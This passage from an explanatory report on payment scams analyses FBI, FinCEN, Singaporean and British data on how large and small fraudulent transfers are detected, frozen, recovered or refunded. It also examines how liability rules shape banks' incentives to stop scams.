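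Size can also determine who gets help after the payment. The FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain is a process for asking banks to freeze money before a scammer withdraws it. *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), from the title insurance trade association ALTA, listed the conditions for international wires at the time. The victim had to have sent at least $50,000 within the previous 72 hours, and someone had to have started a recall through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages.

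It is unclear whether the $50,000 minimum still applies. The FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* refers to "established thresholds" but gives no figure. Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, says only that the process is more likely to start for transfers of $50,000 or more. FinCEN (2026), which contacts the foreign authorities, names no minimum but still says that reporting a wire within 72 hours gives the best chance of success.

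In practice, the process handles large losses. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* lists 3,574 cases within the United States in 2025, with losses totaling $833 million, or about $233,000 per case. Subtracting these from the FBI's overall totals leaves 326 international cases averaging about $1 million. Both groups include cases with victims aged 60 and over, who lost about $102,000 on average. The FBI encourages people to file a complaint whatever they have lost, but someone who lost $70 is unlikely to get an international recall.

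### Can a thief escape notice by taking a little at a time?

Florêncio and Herley considered whether a thief could do better by stealing small sums, and thought it unlikely. Suppose the thief wants $10,000 and takes it in 1,000 transfers of $10. Let *r* be the chance that somebody detects any one transfer. The chance that nobody detects any of them is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times, so for even odds of escaping notice the thief needs:

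- (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰ > 0.5

This requires *r* to be below 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400. A thief who takes the $10,000 in one transfer has the same odds with a 50% chance of detection. Florêncio and Herley conclude that large transfers seem the better approach.

The calculation counts the whole theft as a failure if anyone detects a single transfer. That is reasonable when all 1,000 transfers come from one account, because a customer who spots one strange $10 payment will probably look for others, and the bank can try to reverse them all. It is much less reasonable when each payment comes from a different person. If *r* is 1%, the chance that all 1,000 go undetected is about 1 in 23,000, but on average only ten victims detect anything. If their complaints affect only their own payments, the thief still keeps $9,900.

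Even strangers' payments may be connected through the account that receives them. Suppose a payment app closes the patio scammer's account the first time it learns of a fraudulent payment, and the scammer has already withdrawn the earlier payments. If the app has a chance *r* of learning about each payment, an average of (1 − *r*)/*r* payments get through. That is 99 payments if *r* is 1%, 19 if it is 5% and 9 if it is 10%. At $70 each, the account would bring in $6,930, $1,330 or $630. Even $630 is more than 30 times the $20 that Socure estimates a false account costs.

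Nearly every patio buyer will realise they have been cheated when the furniture doesn't arrive, so *r* depends mainly on whether they report it. The House Financial Services Committee's *Fighting Back* (2026) refers to the "vast majority" of fraud victims who don't. If one buyer in ten complained to the app and half of those complaints led it to close the account in time, *r* would be 5%. The app could raise *r* without more complaints by looking for accounts that receive the same amount from many strangers, though honest sellers' accounts may look much the same.

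Many transfers sent at once can also be harder to stop than a single one. The FBI reports that thieves who take over an account may send 50 or more transfers at the same time to different recipients at several banks. Detecting one does not stop the others, because they have already left. The victim's bank then has to chase the money through many receiving accounts at once.

### How much detection would make large payments unattractive?

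A simple model shows how the chance of detection and the size of a payment work against each other. Let *x* be the amount of a payment, as before, and let *q*(*x*) be the chance that some firm stops a payment of that size for good. The scammer's expected take from one attempted payment is:

- *x* × (1 − *q*(*x*))

The chances in this table are invented, but they rise with size, as the claim about large transfers requires.

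| Attempted payment | Chance that a firm stops it | Expected take |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | 2% | $68.60 |
| $1,000 | 10% | $900 |
| $10,000 | 30% | $7,000 |
| $50,000 | 50% | $25,000 |
| $100,000 | 80% | $20,000 |

Firms are 25 times as likely to stop the $50,000 payment as the $70 one, but a scammer can still expect to get as much from it as from about 364 payments of $70. A total of $50,000 is not unusual for a cryptocurrency scam. Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* gives an average loss of $62,604 for cryptocurrency complaints, although a victim may lose that much over several payments.

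A larger payment is less attractive to a scammer only if the chance that it gets through falls by a larger factor than the amount rises. Between $70 and $50,000, the amount grows 714-fold while the chance of success falls by about half, from 98% to 50%. Between $50,000 and $100,000, the amount doubles but the chance falls from 50% to 20%, so the scammer's expected take goes down.

A scammer facing those odds could split the $100,000 into ten payments of $10,000. If firms judged each payment separately, the scammer would receive $70,000 on average, compared with $20,000 from a single payment. Scammers who kept their transfers to mules just below $10,000 were responding to a size limit in a similar way.

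Detection can still make a large-payment scam unprofitable if few targets fall for it and persuading them is expensive. But a scammer who halves the cost of each attempt can break even without persuading more targets to pay, even if firms now stop half the payments.

A scammer whose payment fails may also lose the receiving account and any other money in it, which the model ignores. With the invented chances above, a $70 payment stops being worth attempting once each detection costs the scammer an extra $3,430. For a $50,000 payment, that threshold is $50,000. By Krebs's estimate, a mule was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. It could make sense to risk such an account for $50,000 but not for $70 at a time, so small-payment scams need cheap, disposable accounts.

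## How much is stopped or recovered when someone intervenes?

In August 2025, people buying a home wired more than $449,000 to a scammer after receiving an email that seemed to come from their lawyers. They reported the fraud to their bank, and their lawyers tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. The FBI then asked the receiving bank to freeze the account and learned that the full amount was still there, on hold.

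Agencies measure stopped and recovered money in different ways. Frozen money may take years to return to its owner, or may never return. Money "saved" by a warning never left the victim, so any figure for it is an estimate of how much the victim stood to lose.

### How often does a recall work?

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which runs the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, handled the home buyers' case. If a complaint meets the criteria, the team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank. If it learns that the money has moved to another bank, it can ask that bank for a freeze too.

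In 2025 the team took up 3,900 incidents, in which scammers tried to steal $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%.

| | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers within the United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Transfers abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Victims aged 60 and over (included above) | 642 | $65 million | $33 million | 50% |

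The FBI's 58% success rate covers only the cases that the team took up, about one for every 259 complaints the bureau received. The $679 million frozen is about 3% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime that year. Business email compromise might be a fairer comparison, because its victims usually pay by wire. They lost $3.05 billion, so banks froze at most 22% of those losses, and that assumes all the frozen money came from these cases.

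The rate was higher in fiscal 2021, when the team reported 74% on 1,726 cases, according to Schneider Downs. The team now handles more tech-support scams and account takeovers, and a takeover can spread the money across dozens of accounts at once. Criminals may also be moving money faster, but the totals aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Officials stress speed. Malaysia's deputy home minister speaks of a "golden period" of 24 hours, while FinCEN gives 72. The FBI and FinCEN don't break down their totals by how long victims waited to report, so the totals don't show how quickly the chance of recovery falls. People who report early may also have easier cases. For example, a company's finance department will notice a supplier's missing payment long before a scam victim discovers that the person they trusted doesn't exist.

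### How much frozen money goes back?

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports both the money frozen and the money returned to victims. Its Rapid Response Program asks foreign authorities to stop transfers that have left the United States. The program overlaps with the FBI's international cases. In the year to September 2025, it received reports of $362.6 million in stolen transfers. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million (50%), and victims got back $95.5 million (26%).

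Since 2015 the program has frozen over $1.76 billion and returned $991 million. The difference, about $769 million, is more than the program would freeze in four years at the 2025 rate. Either returns often take many years, or much of the money never goes back to the victims.

The share returned can be much lower. According to Newswav's *RM2.4b frozen in January as scam hotline proves critical*, Malaysia had returned only RM321.3 million, or 13%, of the money it froze. The headline dates the whole RM2.4 billion to January 2026, when the national hotline took 19,438 calls. That would be more than RM120,000 per call, so the total may cover a longer period.

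FinCEN's program also freezes a much larger share of losses from business email compromise than from investment fraud. It froze $91.0 million from business email compromise and $39.9 million from investment fraud, even though investment fraud cost the FBI's complainants nearly three times as much. For every $1,000 that complainants lost to business email compromise in 2025, the program froze about $30, compared with less than $5 for investment fraud. The periods covered by the two sets of figures differ by three months, but that can't explain a sixfold gap. Investment fraud victims tend to discover the fraud late, and many have paid in cryptocurrency.

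### Warning people who are still sending money

The FBI launched Operation Level Up in January 2024, with help from the US Secret Service, to reach victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud before they send more money. Agents email first and then phone. In 2025 they notified 3,780 people, 78% of whom were unaware of the scam, and referred 38 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention.

The FBI says it uses complaint data to find victims, and FOX 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up* reports that some people keep dealing with scammers even after reporting them. But people who don't know they are being scammed have no reason to complain, so the FBI must have found most of the people it notified another way. Agents probably trace them through the cryptocurrency ledger, starting from an address that another victim reported. An agent quoted in WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling* describes the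 methods only as "sophisticated cyber techniques".

The same agent describes the savings as money that people "had planned to send to the scammers". Several officials have given running totals:

| Date | People notified | Estimated savings | Savings per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | over 5,000 | $318 million | about $64,000 |
| June 2025 | 6,475 | $401 million | about $62,000 |
| April 2026 | almost 9,000 | $562 million | about $62,000 |
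| November 2026 | over 11,000 | $690 million | about $63,000 |

The first row comes from WMAR-2 News, the second from the law firm Orrick, and the third from the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). The last row comes from the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers* (2026), in which the FBI's director credits a wider campaign, Operation Blackout. Blackout presumably includes Level Up, since its totals continue the series.

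The average saving has barely changed in almost two years and is close to $62,604, the average loss in the FBI's cryptocurrency complaints. The match may be a coincidence, but the table would also look like this if the FBI counted each warning as saving one average loss.

Even if people reported their plans honestly, their answers would overstate the savings. Some victims would have run out of money or become suspicious without the call, and the 22% who already knew about the scam may not have planned to send anything. Others don't believe the warning. A woman whom WMAR-2 News calls Karen thought the FBI's email was a scam, and she estimates that she eventually sent over $3 million. A victim may also save money from one scam and lose it to another, such as a false offer to recover what the first scammers took.

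The FBI could better measure the effect of its calls by phoning people in random order. Agents can't phone everyone on the same day anyway, so this wouldn't leave anyone unprotected for longer. The ledger would then show how much more people at the end of the list sent than people at the top.

Taken at face value, the 2025 savings of $226 million equal about 3% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud that year. In Singapore, police and their partners claim to prevent far more. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025), they averted at least S$483 million in losses in 2024, while victims lost S$1.1 billion. The S$483 million covers all kinds of scam and rests on an estimate of what victims would otherwise have done.

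Singapore's figures also allow a rough estimate of *s*, the share of attempted payments that somebody stops. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that S$147.3 million was recovered in 2024. Adding the S$483 million in averted losses gives about S$630 million stopped out of S$1.6 billion attempted, or 39%. Including payments that banks blocked without involving the police would raise the estimate. On the other hand, it relies on the police's estimate of averted losses and counts all the recovered money as safe. The recovery figure is firmer than the figure for averted losses, but it has also changed, from the more than S$182 million that the police first reported for 2024.

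### Freezing and seizing cryptocurrency

In October 2023, an older man in Elyria, Ohio, called a number that appeared in an alert on his laptop. A scammer posing as an Apple employee told him that his retirement account was under attack and persuaded him to install screen-sharing software. The scammer used it to open an account for him at a cryptocurrency exchange. The man wired $425,000, his life savings, in three payments to accounts of this kind, and the scammer emptied them. The US Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress on Department of Justice Activities* (2025) describes what followed:

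| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 October to 1 November 2023 | The victim wires $425,000 |
| December 2023 | Tether, the stablecoin issuer, freezes an address holding $947,883, including $105,615 traced to him |
| July 2024 | A court issues a seizure warrant, after which Tether transfers the tokens to the government |
| April 2025 | A court awards him the $105,615 and the government the rest |
| August 2025 | The Justice Department agrees to pay him the other $319,385 from the forfeited money |

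Tether acted within about two months of the last payment, but the decision to repay the victim in full took another 20 months. He was also lucky to get it all back, because investigators traced only a quarter of his money to the frozen address. The rest of his repayment came from tokens that prosecutors attributed to other frauds. If the victims of those frauds had all claimed their share, there might not have been enough for everyone.

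Larger freezes involve more people and more competing claims. The US Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025) asked a court for $225.4 million in Tether that investigators had linked to over 430 suspected victims. That is about $524,000 each, more than eight times the average cryptocurrency loss reported to the FBI, which suggests that many victims were still unidentified. Officials can't distribute the tokens to victims until the court decides that the government may keep them.

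The FBI's director said that Operation Blackout had seized nearly $17 billion by November 2026, about four-fifths of what people reported losing to all internet crime in 2025. Most of it may come from a single case. In October 2025, US prosecutors sought forfeiture of bitcoin then worth about $15 billion, which they linked to the chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. A criminal organisation can accumulate money over many years from victims in many countries, so the total is a poor measure of the share of American losses that was stopped. The director gave no figure for money returned to victims.

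The people Level Up contacts still rarely recover money. An agent in Baltimore told WMAR-2 News that he had called about 60 victims and only one had got money back. One agent's calls are a tiny sample, and some of those victims may have received money later, as the man in Ohio did.

### Do delays and limits work?

A freeze has to catch money that is already moving. A bank can avoid that problem by holding the payment before it leaves, provided the bank can use the delay to persuade the customer not to send it.

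Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They have a financial reason to do so because they must refund many victims. According to the consumer organisation Which?, victims got back 88% of their losses under the refund scheme.

A three-day hold leaves plenty of time to phone a real lawyer and discover that the account details are false. It may help Helen less, because she has already withdrawn $200 from Daniel's site and still talks to him every day. He can tell her that banks always try to scare people away from cryptocurrency. Cleveland Scene describes a victim who sent $100,000 from his Chase account after ignoring on-screen questions, including "Did you meet someone online?", even though he had met "Kristina" online. A hold makes a customer like him wait, but someone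 still has to get him to answer the questions.

Singapore's main banks introduced a check in October 2025 that doesn't depend on the customer's answers. If an account holds at least S$50,000 and an online payment would bring the total leaving it within 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank holds the payment for a day or rejects it. Because the rule applies to the total, splitting a large payment into smaller ones on the same day doesn't avoid the check, but a scammer can still avoid it by spreading the payments over a week or two.

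The check applies only when more than S$25,000 leaves the account. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*, 69.5% of scam cases in the first half of 2026 involved losses below S$5,000, so the check could hardly have stopped them. It was better suited to the 4.7% of cases with losses of at least S$100,000, the kind that ruin people.

Singaporeans lost S$410.6 million to scams in that half-year, 17.9% less than in the first half of 2025. This comparison is not a reliable measure of the new check's effect, because police totals grow as late reports come in. When the 2025 half-year figures first came out, Fintech News Singapore reported cryptocurrency losses of S$81.6 million as nearly 18% of the total, which implies a total of about S$455 million. The police now put it at S$500.2 million. Comparing the first estimates for each half-year gives a fall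 of only about 10%.

Losses were also falling before the check began. They dropped by S$199 million between 2024 and 2025, but four cases had accounted for S$237.9 million in 2024, so the absence of similarly large cases could explain the whole decline. The number of scam cases also fell by 27.6%, mostly because there were fewer job scams, online-shopping scams and calls from people posing as friends. A check on rapidly emptied accounts is unlikely to have prevented many of these scams.

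Another Singaporean safeguard, Money Lock, lets customers set savings aside so that nobody can withdraw them online in the usual way. By June 2025, more than 370,000 customers had locked more than S$30 billion, an average of about S$81,000 each. The lock is a strong defence against a thief with a stolen password. A deceived customer can still unlock the money herself, though the extra step gives her time to reconsider.

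Scammers have found ways around the banking system. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports that Singapore police recorded at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims bought gold bars and handed them over. Gold is harder for the authorities to track. Fintech News Singapore was already reporting this trend in the first half of the year, so the October check can't have started it, though earlier safeguards may have. The 131 cases are only about one in 285 of the year's scams, too few to account for much of the fall in bank losses unless the amounts were very large.

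Limits on crypto ATMs work by slowing the victim down. California lets an operator take no more than $1,000 a day from each customer. At that rate, Helen would need 85 days to send $85,000 through one operator's machines, and her family might notice in that time. But she could visit a second operator's machine, or Daniel could send her to an online exchange, where the limit doesn't apply. Victims lost over $333 million through these machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 3% of the cryptocurrency losses reported to the FBI. So even a perfect limit wouldn't prevent most of the losses, although it would do more for people over 60, who make up most of the machines' victims.

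### How many honest customers have to wait?

A bank that held every payment would stop a great many scams and lose its customers. How many honest payments it delays for each scam it catches depends on how common scams are among the payments it checks. Let *b* be the share of those payments that are scams, *h* the share of scams the check catches, and *f* the share of honest payments it holds by mistake. Then:

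- honest payments delayed per scam caught = (1 − *b*) × *f* / (*b* × *h*)

Banks seldom publish these rates, so the following figures are invented. Suppose a check catches 60% of scams and wrongly holds 1% of honest payments. In the first row, the bank applies the check to every payment, and in the second, only to large first payments to a cryptocurrency exchange, where scams are more common.

| Per million payments checked | Scams | Scams caught | Honest payments delayed | Delayed per scam caught |
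|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments (1 in 10,000 is a scam) | 100 | 60 | 9,999 | 167 |
| Large first payments to an exchange (1 in 200) | 5,000 | 3,000 | 9,950 | 3 |

The check is equally accurate in both rows, but it delays about 50 times as many honest customers per scam caught when the bank applies it to every payment. If each needless delay costs $5 in staff time and inconvenience, catching one scam costs about $833 in the first row and $17 in the second. As with manual reviews, spending $833 to catch one scam makes sense only for large payments.

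A bank can catch a scam and still fail to stop it, because the victim may insist on paying after the hold. If half of victims do so, the bank delays about 333 honest payments for each scam it stops in the first row, and about seven in the second. A mistaken delay can also cost far more than $5. Someone buying a flat may well move more than half her savings in a day, which Singapore's check is designed to detect, and she could lose the flat if the money arrives late.

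### Is money easier to recover before it becomes cryptocurrency?

Singapore's published figures allow a direct comparison between recoveries of cryptocurrency and ordinary money. Malay Mail (2026) reports how much of each police recovered in 2025, and ScamShield's *Cryptocurrency Related Scams* gives the cryptocurrency losses. Subtracting those losses from the year's total losses of S$913.1 million gives the losses in ordinary money.

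| 2025 | Lost | Recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary money | S$730.9 million | S$117.7 million | 16.1% |
| Cryptocurrency | S$182.2 million | S$22.8 million | 12.5% |

"Recovered" here means that police froze the money in a scammer's or mule's account or wallet. The police say it doesn't mean victims got the money back.

The gap is surprisingly small given that no bank can recall a cryptocurrency payment. It probably helps that some tokens can be frozen, including Tether, one of the three cryptocurrencies that victims most often lose. But the true recovery rate for people who paid in cryptocurrency may be below 12.5%. If a victim pays a mule by bank transfer and the mule buys tokens, the table may count the loss as ordinary money but the frozen tokens as cryptocurrency.

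The difference between cryptocurrency and ordinary money is clearer before the money leaves the victim. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police and their partners helped victims avoid losing S$115.4 million in ordinary money and S$11.7 million in cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency made up 9% of the losses prevented, compared with 20% of the losses suffered in 2025. Part of the reason may be that a payment banks stop on its way to an exchange is still ordinary money, and may be counted that way.

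Money can end up out of reach even if it isn't converted to cryptocurrency. Police in Singapore failed to freeze five-sixths of the losses in ordinary money. According to AskGov's government page *What happens after I lodge a police report for scam-related cases?*, the chances of recovery are very low once money has left the country. Recovery is still possible, as Moratti and Fideuram found when foreign banks still held some of their money.

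## Why do large transfers still account for most of the money lost?

Banks and police stop some large payments, but large losses still account for most of the money people report losing. In 2025 the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Investment fraud and business email compromise made up less than 10% of the complaints but 56% of the losses.

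Large transfers still account for most of the money lost, which is a serious objection to the claim that they limit the harm. If having to move a large sum protected people well, the scams that depend on large sums shouldn't be the most costly.

### Where the losses are

These are some of the FBI's figures for 2025, with the average loss worked out for each crime type:

| Crime type | Complaints | Lost | Average per complaint |
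|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Tech or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | 56,478 | $503 million | $8,900 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |

The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. If a phishing email leads a company to pay a false invoice, the loss probably counts as business email compromise, so the phishing total understates the money lost through phishing. Helen's $70 patio set would count as non-delivery. The average reported loss in that category is $8,900, so people who lose $70 probably seldom tell the FBI.

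If enough small losses go unreported, large transfers could account for less than half of the money lost, but there would have to be a great many of them. Victims reported losing $842 million to the last three crime types in the table, compared with $11.7 billion to investment fraud and business email compromise. For actual losses to be equal, the ratio of actual to reported losses would have to be about 14 times as high for those three types.

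Investment fraud has also grown quickly. Complaints rose by 84% between 2023 and 2025, while the average loss barely changed, from $115,500 to $118,500. Total losses nearly doubled, almost entirely because there were more complaints. We would expect this if checks on payments reduce what scammers get from each attempt but don't limit the number of attempts. However, some of the rise in complaints may come from victims becoming more likely to report.

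None of these totals include money that banks stopped before it left victims' accounts, so they don't measure how much larger the losses would be without checks. They are good evidence against a ceiling on the total harm, but not against the idea that checks save some of the money.

### Do AI scams take less than cryptocurrency scams?

The FBI counted 181,565 complaints involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $11.37 billion, and 22,364 mentioning AI, with losses of $893 million. The averages are about $63,000 and $40,000, which might suggest that AI-enabled scams are smaller. But many complaints belong to both groups. The FBI counts the overlap once in its section on AI and again in its section on cryptocurrency, and gets different answers:

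| Complaints mentioning | Number | Lost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 181,565 | $11.37 billion | $62,600 |
| AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| Both (AI section) | 7,623 | $659 million | $86,400 |
| Both (cryptocurrency section) | 8,712 | $742 million | $85,100 |
| AI but not cryptocurrency | 13,652 to 14,741 | $152 million to $235 million | $11,100 to $15,900 |

On either count, at least 74% of the money in the AI complaints was lost in cases that also involved cryptocurrency. Most of the money was also lost to investment fraud, at $632 million in 4,356 complaints, or about $145,000 each. The other AI complaints averaged $14,500, so the overall AI average is high mainly because it includes scams like Helen's.

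The AI total is also a poor measure of how often scammers use AI. The FBI applies the label when a complaint refers to AI, and victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them. The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. If most of the gangs behind the $7.2 billion in cryptocurrency investment fraud use ChatGPT as routinely as the insiders Gressel and colleagues asked about it, AI-enabled scams took several times $893 million.

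The label can also include scams that didn't use AI. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading bot" would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if people wrote every message.

The cryptocurrency total may count some losses twice. It includes $1.4 billion from 10,516 complaints about recovery scams, in which a scammer offers to get back money that the victim has already lost. The FBI removes duplicate losses where it can, but warns that the $1.4 billion may include what victims lost in the original scam.

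### Is the true figure $148 billion?

Many victims never complain to the FBI, so the real losses must be higher than $20.9 billion. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates them at $148.2 billion by extrapolating from the FBI's total. In a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, about 14% of fraud victims said they had reported the crime to law enforcement, so the federation multiplied the FBI's total by 7.1 (roughly 1 divided by 0.14).

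The method assumes that people who don't report lose as much on average as people who do. Suppose that 100 people lose $100,000 each and half of them report it, while 900 people lose $500 each and a tenth of them report it. Then 140 of the 1,000 victims (14%) report losses totaling $5.05 million. Multiplying that by 7.1 gives an estimate of $35.8 million, but the victims actually lost $10.45 million, about twice the reported amount.

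The multiplier of 7.1 may also be too low. Somebody who reports a scam to the local police counts among the 14%, but the loss may never reach the FBI's complaint centre. People who lose their savings may be too ashamed to report it, and some don't yet know that they have been cheated. The federation calls its choice conservative because some studies have found reporting rates of 4% to 5%. Those rates would put the total between $418 billion and $522 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on an uncertain reporting rate.

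The estimate can't show whether large or small losses matter more, because the federation multiplies every category of loss by the same factor, 7.1. This raises cryptocurrency losses to $80.7 billion and AI losses to $6.3 billion, but leaves each category's share of the total unchanged.

### How many people account for most of the money?

A few enormous losses can raise the average even when most losses are small. The FBI doesn't publish a full breakdown by size, but it counts the people who lost more than $100,000. In 2025, 18,589 people who filed cryptocurrency complaints had lost that much, or about one in ten. Among complainants aged 60 and over, 12,444 had, or about one in 16.

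The FBI doesn't say how much these 12,444 people lost in total, but they probably account for most of the $7.7 billion lost by complainants aged 60 and over. If they accounted for less than half, the other 188,822 complainants would have lost more than $20,500 each on average. That seems unlikely, since about a quarter of all complaints from this age group were about phishing, where the average loss was $1,600.

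Older people lose more partly because they have more money. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, complainants in their twenties lost about $25,400 on average, and those aged 60 and over lost about $202,000.

British figures are more detailed. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade association for British banks, covers 248,070 cases in 2025 in which customers made the payments themselves. They lost £576.4 million. The table shows five of the eight kinds of scam that the association counts:

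| Scam | Cases | Lost | Average per case | Payments per case | Average per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 175,809 | £118.1 million | £670 | 1.5 | £450 |
| Romance | 6,335 | £39.2 million | £6,190 | 9.7 | £640 |
| Investment | 14,893 | £221.5 million | £14,900 | 3.8 | £3,900 |
| False invoice | 2,305 | £41.3 million | £17,900 | 1.6 | £11,100 |
| Fake chief executive | 197 | £5.6 million | £28,400 | 1.3 | £22,200 |

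Purchase scams, such as the one with the patio set, made up 71% of cases and 20% of the money lost. Investment scams made up 6% of cases and 38% of the money.

Refunds make the difference larger. Victims of purchase scams got back 78% of what they lost, while victims of investment scams got back 48%. Of the £222 million that victims did not get back, investment scams account for 52% and purchase scams for 12%.

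Small losses add up to more if we include unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment instead of the customer. British banks recorded 3.8 million such cases in 2025, nearly all on cards, with an average loss of about £184. These losses totalled £703.4 million, more than customers lost by sending money to scammers themselves. Some of these cases begin with criminals tricking people into revealing the one-time passcodes that approve card payments. But banks refund almost all of the affected cardholders.

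### Large losses don't always need large transfers

The last column of the British table also weakens the claim about large transfers. A romance scam costs its victim more than nine times as much as a purchase scam, but its average payment is only £640, compared with £450 for a purchase scam. A bank that looked at each payment separately would see little difference in size.

Investment scams involve larger payments, but the average payment of £3,900 is still far less than the £14,900 that the average victim loses. A few transfers are probably very large, often those at the end. Even so, many people lose a large sum through payments that wouldn't look unusual individually. UK Finance says that investment scams often begin with small payments, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect.

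Helen's payments show why. Her first was $500, and the next three were 9, 5.6 and 3.4 times the one before. If her bank compared each payment with the previous one to the same exchange, the increase to $85,000 would look the least unusual. The bank would do better to compare her total payments with her savings.

Cash limits have the same weakness. The FBI received 6,188 complaints from people aged 60 and over about scams involving crypto ATMs, and they lost about $41,600 each. Few people would feed that much cash into a machine in one visit. (The FBI puts total losses through these machines at $389 million, more than the $333 million that Tom's Hardware gives.)

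### Why suspicious payments still go through

A bank that notices an unusual payment still has to convince a customer whom the scammer may have coached. UK Finance says that people who trust the recipient are likely to pay despite an on-screen warning.

The scams that have grown in Britain are the ones that banks' checks are least able to detect. Some scammers redirect a payment that the victim meant to send to a real lawyer, supplier or government office. Banks can often catch these scams because the name on the account doesn't match the one the customer typed. They accounted for over half of the money that customers sent to scammers in 2020, but less than a quarter by 2025. Name checks can't detect scams in which the victim pays the person or firm they intended to pay, but that person or firm turns out to be a fraud. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in a single year.

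Name checks don't help Helen either, because she is paying an exchange account in her own name. Once she sends cryptocurrency from that account, nobody can reverse the transfer.

Fewer customers now meet bank staff who might ask questions. British customers made only 1% of their payments to scammers in a bank branch in 2025, and 79% through a mobile banking app. Branch staff can call the police if they suspect a scam, and UK Finance says that this prevented £58.8 million in losses during the year. Customers lost £35.8 million through payments made in branches. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the police also respond to cases such as rogue builders waiting outside for their money. But they suggest that staff are quite good at spotting scams when they meet the victim.

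Scammers also direct money to places where the victim's bank has less influence. British victims made 12,312 payments to accounts abroad in 2025, twice as many as the year before, and the amount rose by 40% to £69.6 million. A foreign bank has no relationship with the victim and is supervised by a different regulator.

### Who pays if the bank lets the payment through?

A bank may also have little reason to try harder, because somebody else bears the loss. Take the earlier example of manual reviews, in which a bank spends $8,000 for every scam payment it stops. If the bank bears a share *k* of its customers' losses, reviews save it money only on payments above:

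- $8,000 / *k*

A bank that bears the whole loss should review payments above $8,000. The threshold rises to $16,000 if the bank bears half the loss, and to $160,000 if it bears 5%, perhaps because it refunds a few customers to keep their business. A bank that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to review any payment. Liability matters much less when checks are cheap. With the 5-cent automated check, the threshold is $20 for a bank that bears the whole loss and $400 for one that bears 5%.

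The United States, Britain and Singapore have divided these losses differently. The table shows what each country's main rules would require if Helen lived there:

| How Helen lost the money | United States | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used her password | Bank usually refunds all but $50 if she reports it promptly | Bank usually refunds her | After phishing, a bank or phone company pays if it failed in a listed duty |
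| She paid a mule in her own country | No general duty to refund | Banks refund up to £85,000 | No duty to refund |
| She paid a mule abroad | No general duty to refund | No duty to refund | No duty to refund |
| She paid her own account at an exchange and sent tokens to the scammers | No general duty to refund | Usually no duty to refund | No duty to refund |

American banks therefore have a strong financial reason to stop thieves and a much weaker one to stop customers from making a mistake. Some refund customers voluntarily, and a court may find a bank liable in a particular case. But an American bank that lets Helen's $85,000 through will usually bear none of the loss, though it may lose her as a customer.

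Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, covers only phishing, in which a victim enters login details on a fake site and a thief then uses them. The bank pays if it failed in one of its duties, such as sending the customer an alert. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim gets nothing under the framework. It doesn't cover payments that victims make themselves, as Helen did.

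It may still help some of those victims indirectly, because one of a bank's duties is to watch for accounts that empty quickly.

Britain goes furthest in requiring banks to refund victims. Since October 2024, the sending and receiving banks have had to split the cost of each refund equally. The sending bank normally has five business days to pay. It can deduct up to £100 from each claim and can refuse a customer who ignored warnings or was otherwise grossly negligent, but neither exception applies if the customer's vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which runs the scheme, victims received £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims.

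However, nearly a third of the 438,300 claims in that period didn't qualify. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, gives a lower refund rate of 65%, up from 54% before the scheme. That figure includes scams that banks don't have to refund, such as those where the victim sent money to a cryptocurrency exchange. The £85,000 limit matters much less, since it covers more than 95% of the money in qualifying claims. In Britain, Helen would have trouble getting a refund because of the route her money took rather than the amount.

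### Did British banks stop more scams once they had to pay?

If banks let scams through because others bear the loss, making banks pay should lead them to stop more scams. Some evidence for this came before the scheme began. Banks that had signed an earlier voluntary code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, compared with 17% at most other firms. Average scam losses on payments covered by the code were just over a quarter of those on other payments. But the signatories included most of the big banks, which may have had better fraud controls or less risky customers anyway.

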